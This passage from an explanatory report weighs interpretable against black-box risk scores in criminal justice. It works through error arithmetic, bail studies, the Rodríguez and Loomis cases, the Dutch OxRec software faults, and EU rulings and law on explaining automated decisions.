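At an AUC of 0.70, the cut-off that selects exactly 2,000 people is 1.11 standard deviations above the non-reoffenders' average score. About 35.6% of the reoffenders (1,067 people) and 13.3% of the others (933 people) score above it. The same calculation gives the other rows.

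| AUC | Detained, would reoffend | Detained, would not | Released, would reoffend | People who change places, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,067 | 933 | 1,933 | – |
| 0.71 | 1,094 | 906 | 1,906 | 26 |
| 0.73 | 1,147 | 853 | 1,853 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 1,202 | 798 | 1,798 | 135 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.)

A gain of 0.01 therefore keeps 26 people who would not have reoffended out of jail and detains 26 more who would have. A gain of 0.03 raises each number to 80. In a state with 250,000 defendants, the 26 would be about 650. But even at 0.75, four in ten of the people in jail would not have reoffended.

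The 26 is a net figure, and many more people may get a different result. In Catalonia, pairs of the equally good points scores that Singh and Castillo collected disagreed on an average of 9% of prisoners. Switching from a regression to a black box could likewise change the outcome for hundreds of the 10,000 defendants, with most of the changes cancelling out in the totals.

### How bad is each kind of mistake?

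Whether 26 exchanges matter depends on how bad it is to detain someone harmless compared with releasing someone who reoffends. If a missed reoffender is r times as bad as a wrongful detention, the least harmful threshold is again 1 / (1 + r). The next table applies this rule to the same 10,000 defendants with an AUC of 0.70. The last column shows how much harm an AUC of 0.71 would prevent, measured in wrongful detentions.

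| A missed reoffender is | Threshold | Detained | Wrongly detained | Reoffenders missed | Value of 0.01 more AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-tenth as bad as a wrongful detention | 91% | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| equally bad | 50% | 1,120 | 460 | 2,340 | about 40 |
| twice as bad | 33% | 3,660 | 1,970 | 1,310 | about 95 |
| five times as bad | 17% | 7,970 | 5,210 | 240 | about 95 |

Someone who thinks a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a missed reoffender would detain nobody based on this score, so a slightly more accurate one would have no value to them. If they instead thought a missed reoffender was twice as bad as a wrongful detention, they would detain more than a third of all defendants and would value the extra accuracy. This calculation leaves out the harm of detaining a future reoffender, who may lose a job or a home over a minor offence.

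A court that detains the 20% of defendants with the highest risk scores is implicitly weighing missed reoffenders against wrongful detentions. At an AUC of 0.70, the lowest-risk person it detains has a 43% risk of reoffending, so the cutoff makes sense only if a missed reoffender is about 1.35 times as bad as a wrongful detention.

Moving the threshold affects far more people than a small accuracy gap does. If the court detained the top 25% instead of the top 20%, it would catch 205 more reoffenders and jail 295 more people who would not have reoffended. To catch as many reoffenders as the score with an AUC of 0.71, a court using the less accurate score would have to detain only 62 more people, including 36 who would not have reoffended. Detention would still harm those 36 people, and a more accurate score can reduce both kinds of mistake, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing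 the other.

Two models can also tie on a standard measure but suit agencies with different values, as CatBoost and the lowest-of-78 policy did in Catalonia. The error rates that Singh and Castillo report imply that the policy wrongly flagged about 250 fewer people than CatBoost and missed about 104 more reoffenders. The policy is therefore better only for an agency that thinks a missed reoffender is less than 2.4 times as bad as a wrongly flagged prisoner.

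### A simulation of New York's bail decisions

The best-known estimate of what a black box could do for defendants and victims comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained gradient-boosted trees on some cases and tested the trees on others. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date, although they call it "crime" for short.

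If the city had used the trees to decide whom to jail, and had jailed as many people as the judges did, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Judges there jailed about 26% of defendants, so this would have kept up to roughly 1,100 more of every 10,000 defendants out of jail. The simulated rule could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing.

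The trees achieved these results with an AUC of only 0.707. They could improve so much on judges' decisions because judges often misjudged risk. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the trees rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the trees with a logistic regression. The two models often picked different people as the riskiest 1%, and those the trees picked missed court more often. This favours complex models if a court wants to detain only a handful of extreme cases, but it matters less if the court jails a quarter of defendants. A regression would probably have kept most of the gain over the judges, since regressions elsewhere also reach an AUC of about 0.70.

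### Outcomes that nobody observed

All such estimates have to deal with selective labels, which means that outcomes are missing for jailed defendants. Suppose 100 defendants have the same age and record. A judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, and jails 40. If the judge chose at random, about eight of those 40 would have missed court. If she jailed some because they were drunk or had packed a suitcase, the number might be 20. The records are consistent with both possibilities, but a score fitted to the released defendants will assign a 20% risk to all 100.

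A judge hears about a released defendant who disappears, but never about a jailed one who would have returned to court. This imbalance may make decision-makers too harsh, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases reach them more or less at random. Here is how their method works, with invented numbers:

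1. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 90 miss court.
2. Stricter judges, who see similar defendants, release 80, and 12 of the 80 miss court.
3. The model picks the ten riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judges released. Five of those ten did in fact miss court.
4. If the lenient judges had jailed those ten as well, they would have released 80 people, nine of whom missed court.

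The model beats the stricter judges by 9 to 12 at the same jailing rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

This method can only test rules that are stricter than the most lenient judges. The estimate of 41.9% fewer people in jail requires releasing people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these people would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. When the researchers assumed instead that the jailed defendants were riskier, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

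Selective labels can also distort the accuracy gap between a black box and a regression. Both models learn from released defendants, who include few of the people who look most dangerous. For those people, the regression extends its linear trend, while the black box's trees rely on a few unusual cases. Testing on released defendants can't show which model predicts better for this group.

### A bail rule with two inputs

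Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested how little information a bail rule needs. They built their rules by a method they call "select, regress and round":

1. Select a few inputs, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a lasso logistic regression to those inputs.
3. Rescale the coefficients so that the largest is, say, 3, and round them all to whole numbers.

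Scaling coefficients of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2 so that the largest is 3, then rounding, gives 3, 2 and −1 points. An analyst can do this almost instantly with free software. SLIM instead searches for the best whole-number score. In a test on 21 public datasets from other fields, it proved within six hours that it had found the best score for only seven. Yet the two methods' five-input scores were equally accurate on average, at 86%.

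For bail, Jung and colleagues used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences that a prosecutor's office in a large American city handled between 2010 and 2015. Their first rule had five inputs, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. After talking to experts in the office, they kept only age and missed court dates:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 2 |
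| Aged 31 to 50 | 1 |
| Aged 51 or over | 0 |
| One earlier missed court date | 2 |
| Two or more earlier missed court dates | 3 |

The court releases anyone with three points or fewer without bail. A 28-year-old who has never missed court has two points and goes home. If he had missed one court date, he would have four points and the court would set bail.

Under this rule, the court would release 79% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, and the share who missed court would fall slightly, from 13.3% to 13.0%. That is about 1,000 fewer bail demands per 10,000 defendants. Since 45% of the defendants for whom judges set bail eventually got out anyway, the number spared jail would be closer to 550. Random forests and lasso regressions with all 64 available inputs did about as well as this two-input rule. Judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent: some released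 half of their defendants and others more than 90%.

To estimate these figures, Jung and colleagues used the real outcome where their rule agreed with the judge and a model's prediction where it did not. They repeated the calculation for each judge. Some judges' decisions had happened to match the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so the estimates for those judges relied mostly on real outcomes. For these judges too, the estimated share of missed court dates was 12% to 14%. The conclusions also held when the researchers allowed for a hidden trait that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome.

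The model that filled in the missing outcomes was itself a lasso, which the researchers chose because it predicted better than a random forest. This may have favoured the simple rule. If the forest had captured a real pattern that the lasso missed, the forest's measured performance in those cases would not have improved.

The result also covers only missed court dates after non-violent charges. Rules this short can lose more accuracy elsewhere. On the 21 public datasets, five-input scores averaged an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests that used every input. RiskSLIM's short score for Kentucky was also about 0.05 behind the best black box. By the conversion above, a gap of that size moves about 135 people each way, five times as many as a gap of 0.01. A court that wants a score short enough to fit on an index card should therefore check how much accuracy it loses on the court's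 own records, and consider a longer regression if the loss is large.

### How large a gap is worth paying for?

An agency could set a fixed tolerance in advance, for example by adopting the readable model whenever its AUC is within 0.01 of the best black box. This is easy to check and stops officials from adjusting the standard after they see which model scored higher. But someone has to choose the tolerance. Jung and colleagues point out that no automatic procedure can choose the number of inputs and the size of the weights unless somebody first decides how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

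The effect of a given tolerance also depends on the offence and the jurisdiction. If only 1% of the 10,000 defendants would commit the offence in question and the court still detained the top 20%, a gap of 0.01 would move fewer than two people each way between detention and release, though the offence might be murder. In a small jurisdiction, chance can move a measured AUC by more than 0.01, so a model would often pass or fail the test at random. If an agency replaces a black box with a regression that is 0.01 worse, and later replaces the regression with a points score that is another 0.01 worse, each step passes but the total loss is 0.02. A tolerance works better if the agency states it as a number of people for each offence and always measures the gap from the most accurate model.

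Others would refuse to give up understanding for any gain in accuracy. On this view, each defendant has a right to know why the court is holding him, and better results for other people can't compensate him for losing that right. Unlike a total of errors, this view accounts for the fact that a man jailed on a score he can't check gains nothing from the 26 people who were spared.

But those 26 people also have a strong claim. Each of them would sit in jail for a crime they were not going to commit, because the court preferred a readable score. Their detention would be just as wrong even though nobody can name them in advance. The victims of the 26 missed reoffenders have a claim too. An absolute refusal to use black boxes would also have to hold when the accuracy gap is very large. If the readable score had an AUC of 0.70 and the black box 0.80, the readable score would lead to the detention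 of about 280 more people who would not reoffend and miss about 280 more who would. Even Garrett and Rudin, who defend a right to a glass box, would let the government override it with a much better system. Defenders of the right still need to say how much more accurate that system would have to be.

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad and a wrongful detention lasts 30 days. A gap of 0.01 then means about 52 more mistakes for every 10,000 defendants, equivalent to just under four hours in jail for each defendant. If the average defendant values being able to read the score more than avoiding that time in jail, the court should choose the readable model. At a gap of 0.03, the equivalent is about eleven and a half hours each.

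The sum adds up harms to different people as though they all fell on one person, and its result depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted, which defendants, victims and prosecutors will never agree on. It also assumes that judges follow the score, but they often don't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges ignored the score half the time, whichever model produced it, the gap of 0.01 would move about 13 people each way instead of 26.

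Still, both sides could test the figure this calculation gives. At a gap of 0.01, a readable score makes up for its lower accuracy if it lets people correct one more wrong decision in every 190 cases than they could with a black box. At a gap of 0.03, it would have to let them correct one more in every 63.

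## Whether interpretable scores help people catch errors

Researchers have tested in experiments whether seeing a formula helps people notice mistakes. Courts and probation services have also used readable scores for years, and their experience shows who checks the scores and what happens when they go unchecked.

### Experiments with flats and defendants

The best-known experiments are about property prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) preregistered four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, publishing their plans before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York City flats with the help of a regression that used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants could see the formula and others saw only its prediction. All versions made the same predictions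 for the test flats, so any difference in people's estimates came from what they could see of the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at working out what the model would predict for a new flat, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a price that was far too high for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the visible formula gave people too much to take in, so they paid less attention to how odd the flat was. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual feature seemed to remove the difference.

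Redoing a calculation and noticing that its result is wrong are therefore separate skills, and the formula helped with only the first. The experiments suggest that a judge who glances at a score during a short hearing may miss an error even with the formula available. They don't rule out a benefit for a defence lawyer who already suspects a wrong entry and needs to redo the calculation. The results may also not carry over to courts, because the participants were untrained members of the public, whereas a judge may see the same table of points thousands of times. The model's mistakes also came from unusual flats rather than from false entries or faulty software.

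In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2021) used a task closer to the courts, asking people to predict reoffending with a model's help. Of the four kinds of explanation they compared, a list of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction did the most to help people understand the model and judge when to trust it. A logistic regression provides this list exactly, without a second method. When participants predicted the type of forest on a piece of land, a task they knew little about, many of the explanations did not help. A judge's familiarity with criminal records may therefore matter as much as the form of the score.

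Other experiments tested whether people use a score at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in which participants changed their prediction of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people with a score predicted better than people without one, but their departures from the score made their forecasts less accurate overall than the score alone.

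These laboratory tasks leave out much of what a judge would use to spot an error. Participants read a short description containing the same facts the algorithm had, so they could not discover that a conviction belonged to someone else or that the file omitted a serious threat. In some studies, they also learned after each case whether they had been right. Judges rarely get this feedback, and people predicted considerably worse in studies without it.

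### When judges depart from a score

The first randomised field trial of a risk score in court tested the PSA, whose table of points anyone can read. Judges received the PSA's report in a randomly chosen part of 1,891 cases. When they had it, they followed the recommendation from the local table of release conditions about 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review two analyses, by Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), which found that judges with the report wrongly detained or released about as many people as judges without it. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

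This is disappointing for risk scores in general, but it is weak evidence about readability, because no judge in the trial received a black box's score instead. The trial was also too small to detect the benefit that matters here, which is enough extra corrections to offset a readable score's lower accuracy. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases. If the two groups were equal in size, chance could move the difference between them by about four percentage points either way. Offsetting an accuracy gap of 0.01 would take one extra correction in 190 cases, or about half a percentage point. Offsetting a gap of 0.03 would take one in 63, and even then a trial would need about 13,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the benefit.

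Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the PSA's recommendations with judges' unaided decisions. The recommendations led to more errors and were needlessly harsh in imposing cash bail, so judges may be right when they override them.

The quality of an override seems to depend on the judge. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some beat the algorithm when they overrode it. The researchers then used the case reports to collect facts that the algorithm did not have. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one hardly predicted misconduct.

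These results partly support Rudin's argument that judges can adjust a score for facts it leaves out, since some judges do this well. A published formula would show all of them that the score leaves out the address, but not that the address is best ignored. With only 62 judges, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

Judges override many risk scores for reasons other than errors. Virginia courts used a score to identify people they could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges' departures from its advice depended on a person's age, marital status and employment, and usually led to a more lenient sentence. A judge may spare a 19-year-old prison out of mercy while accepting that young people reoffend more. Black defendants, however, received longer sentences than the advice implied, which may reflect bias. The score's influence also declined over the years.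 Researchers therefore can't use override rates to measure how often judges caught mistakes or followed the score, since judges who agreed with it might have made the same decision without it.

### Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing

Defendants have a strong reason to look for mistakes in their own scoring forms, while most of the people who score them have little reason to check any particular form. Glenn Rodríguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation in prison in New York State, but the parole board turned him down after COMPAS gave him a high score. Legal scholar Rebecca Wexler told his story in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (*The New York Times*, 2017).

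Rodríguez found a wrong answer in his assessment by comparing the form with what he knew of his own history. He could not find out how much that answer had added to his score, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. According to Wexler, he therefore could not explain the effect of the mistake or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, argued that it should release him anyway, and won. He left prison that May.

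In a lecture on interpretable models, Rudin attributes the parole denial to a miscalculated score and warns that a typing error can keep someone in prison for years. This goes further than the evidence, because COMPAS may have calculated the score correctly from a wrong answer. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the right answer would have moved him to a lower category. Even a lower score might not have changed the first board's decision, and the second board released him without a lower score.

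If the weights had been public, Rodríguez could have settled the question about his category himself. Outsiders' attempts to reconstruct COMPAS did not help him because none of them could reproduce an individual's score. But he did not need a readable formula, since staff could have corrected the answer and run the program again, which would work just as well for a random forest. He had no right to make them do this.

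### OxRec, a published formula in faulty software

Unlike Rodríguez, the Dutch probation service had a score with a public formula. From 2018 it used OxRec, a tool from the University of Oxford, in its advice to prosecutors and courts. The developers had published the weights and equations in scientific journals. Yet the service's software never calculated the score correctly, and nobody noticed until the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the code in 2025. The inspectorate published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") in February 2026.

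OxRec estimates the probability that someone will commit any new offence, or a violent one, within one or two years. Staff enter 13 facts, including age, sex, time in detention, education, work, income, neighbourhood and drug use. They must use the tool whenever the service advises on a suspect or a convicted person, and in 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year. The percentage and a category (low, medium or high) go directly into the written advice. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate.

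The developers fitted OxRec by Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that models how quickly people reoffend. It also adds up weighted facts. The standard formula then turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 − S^(e^sum)

S is the share of people with a sum of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period. A weight of 0.571 for drug problems multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77.

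The inspectorate found three faults in the software:

- It swapped the equations for detained and non-detained people. Detained people got estimates that were too low, and everyone else got estimates that were too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as if they had not been detained. Because of the swap, this sent them back to the correct equation, so the two faults cancelled out.
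- For general reoffending, it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug problems, which made the estimates for people with such problems too low.

The wrong drug weight does little harm on its own. It multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77, so someone whose risk should be 36% gets about 34%. The swap did more damage, and so did the way the service left out two of the original inputs. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data used to test the tool did not record it, so the software assumed nobody had it and underestimated the risk of those who did. The other was migration background, which the service dropped to avoid discriminating. It did this without refitting the model, by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, the share of Swedish prisoners in the original data who had one.

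### How many people got the wrong category?

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate calculated the probability twice for each of the roughly 2.9 million possible input combinations, once by the published method and once as the service's software did it.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
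| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The largest errors for general reoffending were more than 15 percentage points. A risk of 30% to 50% counts as medium, so an estimate of 47% instead of the correct 52% moved a person from high to medium. The errors for violence were smaller because its equations for detained and non-detained people differ less.

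In the simulation, about 21% of general predictions fell in the wrong category. That is a share of the possible combinations of answers, and the inspectorate does not describe any weighting by how common each one is. Half of the combinations must describe women, and apparently half describe people with a severe mental illness, both probably far higher shares than among the service's real clients. The software underestimated the risk of everyone with such an illness, so the simulation may exaggerate how often the software rated people too low. Multiplying 21% by 43,500 would give about 9,000 wrong categories a year, but the true number could be much higher or lower. The service could get a better figure by running the answers it has stored since 2018 through the correct formula.

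OxRec would have fit the Netherlands poorly even with correct software. Its weights come from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch service also scores suspects who have not been convicted. The Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 inputs. In the original data, a person counted as having work if they earned money for at least four hours a month, but Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children. When the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the estimated risks were much too high. The developers scaled everyone's risk down but kept the Swedish weights. Finding these problems took data on outcomes and a comparison of definitions, because they are not visible in a list of coefficients.

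### Neighbourhood and income

Publication did lead to scrutiny over possible ethnic profiling. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, pointed out that OxRec uses a neighbourhood score, which could amount to ethnic profiling because many people with a migration background live in certain neighbourhoods. The probation service replied that ethnicity is not one of the tool's inputs, and the responsible minister said the tool selects on socio-economic status. According to the inspectorate, neither explained why the neighbourhood score could not stand in for ethnicity, and the service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination in the following five years.

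The inspectorate applied a test from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use such inputs only under strict conditions, including showing that they make the forecasts substantially better and that no reasonable alternative exists. The service had never compared OxRec with a version without them. It had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that the score changes a person's probability by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, the score can hardly improve the forecasts much, which weakens the case for keeping it. The inspectorate concluded that the current use of both inputs is prohibited.

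It did not show how much either input raised the scores of people with a migration background. The service might be able to estimate this from the stored records if it can link them to data on migration background.

### The suspension

The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped equations that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the government sent the report to parliament. According to the covering letter, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), staff will keep estimating risk by structured professional judgement, with a colleague checking the result. The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has fully verified the software and made the other improvements.

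Members of parliament asked why the pause had taken so long. State secretary Van Bruggen replied in writing on 4 March that the service first had to agree on new working methods to protect the quality of its advice (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026). At the usual rate, staff would have used OxRec about 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause, though the equations were correct for part of that period.

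In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, another member asked whether anyone had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy sentence because of an algorithm's estimate, and Van Bruggen answered no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). This is weak reassurance, because the government also says it cannot find out whether the faults changed any advice or court decision. Staff combined the score with their own judgement, and nobody can reconstruct what they would have thought with a different score. In the same answers, Van Bruggen says the service will remove inputs only if they lead to unjustified distinctions between people. The government promised parliament a progress report for autumn 2026.

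The three organisations that make up the service also publish their algorithms in a national register, according to Reclassering Nederland's *Netherlands probation service*. The register shows which tools they use, but OxRec's faults persisted even after its whole formula was published.

### Why the faults lasted seven years

Anyone with a person's 13 answers and the published equations could have exposed the problem by recalculating one score. The inspectorate found that the software's estimate for general reoffending was never exactly right, although it sometimes matched the correct figure after rounding, so a defence lawyer would not have needed an unusual client to find the error. But a lawyer who assumed that the software followed the published formula had no reason to recalculate scores, and the inspectorate mentions no one who did.

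Probation staff saw the results every day but were badly placed to question them. They could see the percentage and the category but none of the weights, so they could not tell which facts had produced a high score. In its training podcast, the service told staff that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested moving towards OxRec's category when OxRec's percentage was close to the next one. The software prompted staff for a final judgement immediately after showing OxRec's result, and they had to give reasons if they disagreed. Their judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. Some of the five staff interviewed by the inspectorate said that the result could sway them when they were unsure, while others felt free to depart from it.

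Showing staff the weights might not have been enough. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service uses three points-based scores, and its software shows the points for each answer. Staff agreed with those scores slightly more often, in 82.1% of cases. The comparison is rough because these staff have about six months of special training and the software calculated the points correctly, but it provides no evidence that visible points make people more likely to disagree.

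Once somebody did look, the readable formula helped a great deal. The inspectorate could compare the code with the journal and see that 0.512 should have been 0.571. It could also say which people each error affected and in which direction. With a random forest, an auditor would need the developers' own copy of the model, and could then run the same people through both versions to find that the results differed. Tracing the difference to its cause would be harder, though it would still be easy to spot if two whole models had been swapped. The simulation was feasible more because the model had few inputs than because it was a regression. A computer could run 2.9 million combinations through a forest too, but 43 yes-or-no inputs, as in the LS/CMI, would have almost nine trillion.

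A check that took much less work would have caught the swap before the first real case. The developers could have supplied a few invented people, some detained and some not, with the correct probability for each, and the service could have refused to install any version of the software that failed to reproduce those probabilities. This also works for a black box if the developers supply the probabilities. With a published regression, the service, a court or a defence lawyer can calculate them without the developers' help. The inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the faults, and recommended that it verify the software again after every change.

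## What the law requires of a risk score

No American or EU law appears to require courts or agencies to use an interpretable model. Judges and legislators have given people narrower rights, such as the right to see some of the information behind a score, get an explanation of it, or have a person review it. Courts and agencies can respect many of these rights while using a black box, which is partly why Garrett and Rudin want legislation to create a right to an interpretable model, or "glass box."

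### Eric Loomis's challenge to COMPAS

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS risk scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and all three were high. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

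Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the method secret. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his gender into account.

The court rejected all these arguments without dissent. It distinguished Loomis's case from a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. Loomis had the same report as the judge, including his scores and a list of 21 questions with his recorded answers, such as 12 earlier arrests. He could therefore correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

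Under this reasoning, defendants can see the inputs but not the weights. That would not have helped Glenn Rodríguez, who found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not show how it had changed his score.

Secrecy also made the case harder to judge. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court never found out, but still concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse a brief that Northpointe offered to file.

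### The limits and warnings in Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court set limits on how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that includes the scores must warn the judge that

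- Northpointe has used its ownership of COMPAS to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing

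The limits are hard to apply. A judge may consult COMPAS about whether someone would be safe in the community but may not use it to decide whether to send him to prison, and at sentencing these are often the same decision. The warnings are also hard to apply, because a judge learns from them that the formula is secret but not how far to adjust the score.

The court did not have to decide what happens when a secret score changes a sentence, because the trial judge said Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS. It did say a decisive score would raise due process problems, but its concern was individualized sentencing rather than secrecy. The ruling also leaves open whether a model can be too complex. Northpointe could have met Loomis's objection to secrecy by publishing its formula, whether that was a regression or a random forest.

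Some later American law gives defendants more access. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge had violated due process by refusing to let a defendant see his full Level of Service Inventory–Revised assessment. A 2019 Idaho law on pretrial tools goes further by requiring developers to let the public inspect the records they used to build and validate a tool. Developers cannot cite trade secrecy to keep those records from a defendant, and defendants may review all the calculations behind their own scores. The law does not limit how complex those calculations can be.

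### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The strongest objection by a European court to opaque models came in a case about airline passenger data. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send this data to a government unit in each country. The unit's computers compare it with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for identifying people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and an official reviews every match. About five in six of the people the computers flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches, according to a speech by François Biltgen, a judge at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) (Biltgen (2024), in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*).

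In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the EU's Passenger Name Record directive but interpreted it strictly. The court held that countries cannot use self-learning systems that change the criteria for flagging passengers, or the weights of those criteria, without human review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". It added that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy in court.

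The main holding would not exclude most black-box risk scores. It interprets a directive on air travel, and a random forest that analysts fit once and don't update does not change its own criteria. The court's remark about opacity could apply more broadly, since such a forest is just as hard to understand as a self-learning system. That remark rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds national authorities whenever they apply EU law, including the EU's data protection rules for criminal justice. But the court said only that opacity "might" prevent understanding, and it had already excluded self-learning systems on other grounds.

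The CJEU also entitled passengers to learn more about how they were assessed than Loomis could in Wisconsin. Authorities must make sure a flagged passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, although they need not reveal the criteria at first. If the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at stake. Under a rule like this, Loomis could probably have seen how COMPAS weighed his answers.

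### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU said more about explanations in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

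The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

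This standard doesn't clearly favour either kind of model. In the invented example from the first section, an agency could tell the 28-year-old that his risk is 62% with seven recorded convictions and would be 48% with four. It could produce the same kind of explanation from a random forest by running it once with each number of convictions. An agency that published a long regression formula and explained nothing could fail the standard. But the explanation must describe what the agency did, so an approximation from LIME or SHAP would be hard to defend if it gave the wrong reasons.

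It is less certain that the ruling covers criminal justice. The GDPR does not apply to police, prosecutors and other authorities when they process data to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. A separate directive covers that work, and its right of access doesn't explicitly include the logic of automated decisions. But the boundary between the two laws is not always obvious. The Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, applied the GDPR to the probation service's risk scores and faulted the service for not assessing their effects on privacy.

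The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and in court a judge makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself count as the decision if others draw strongly on it. Biltgen explains that a poor score in that case led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. OxRec probably had too little influence to meet this test, since Dutch probation staff sometimes departed from it and a court then made its own decision. A score would more plausibly count as the decision if a parole board almost always followed it.

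### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. An AI system that helps a person judge the risk of reoffending is legal but counts as high-risk. Its developers and users must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep records, and arrange human oversight. The system must be transparent enough for the agency using it to interpret the results, but the Act doesn't require a particular type of model.

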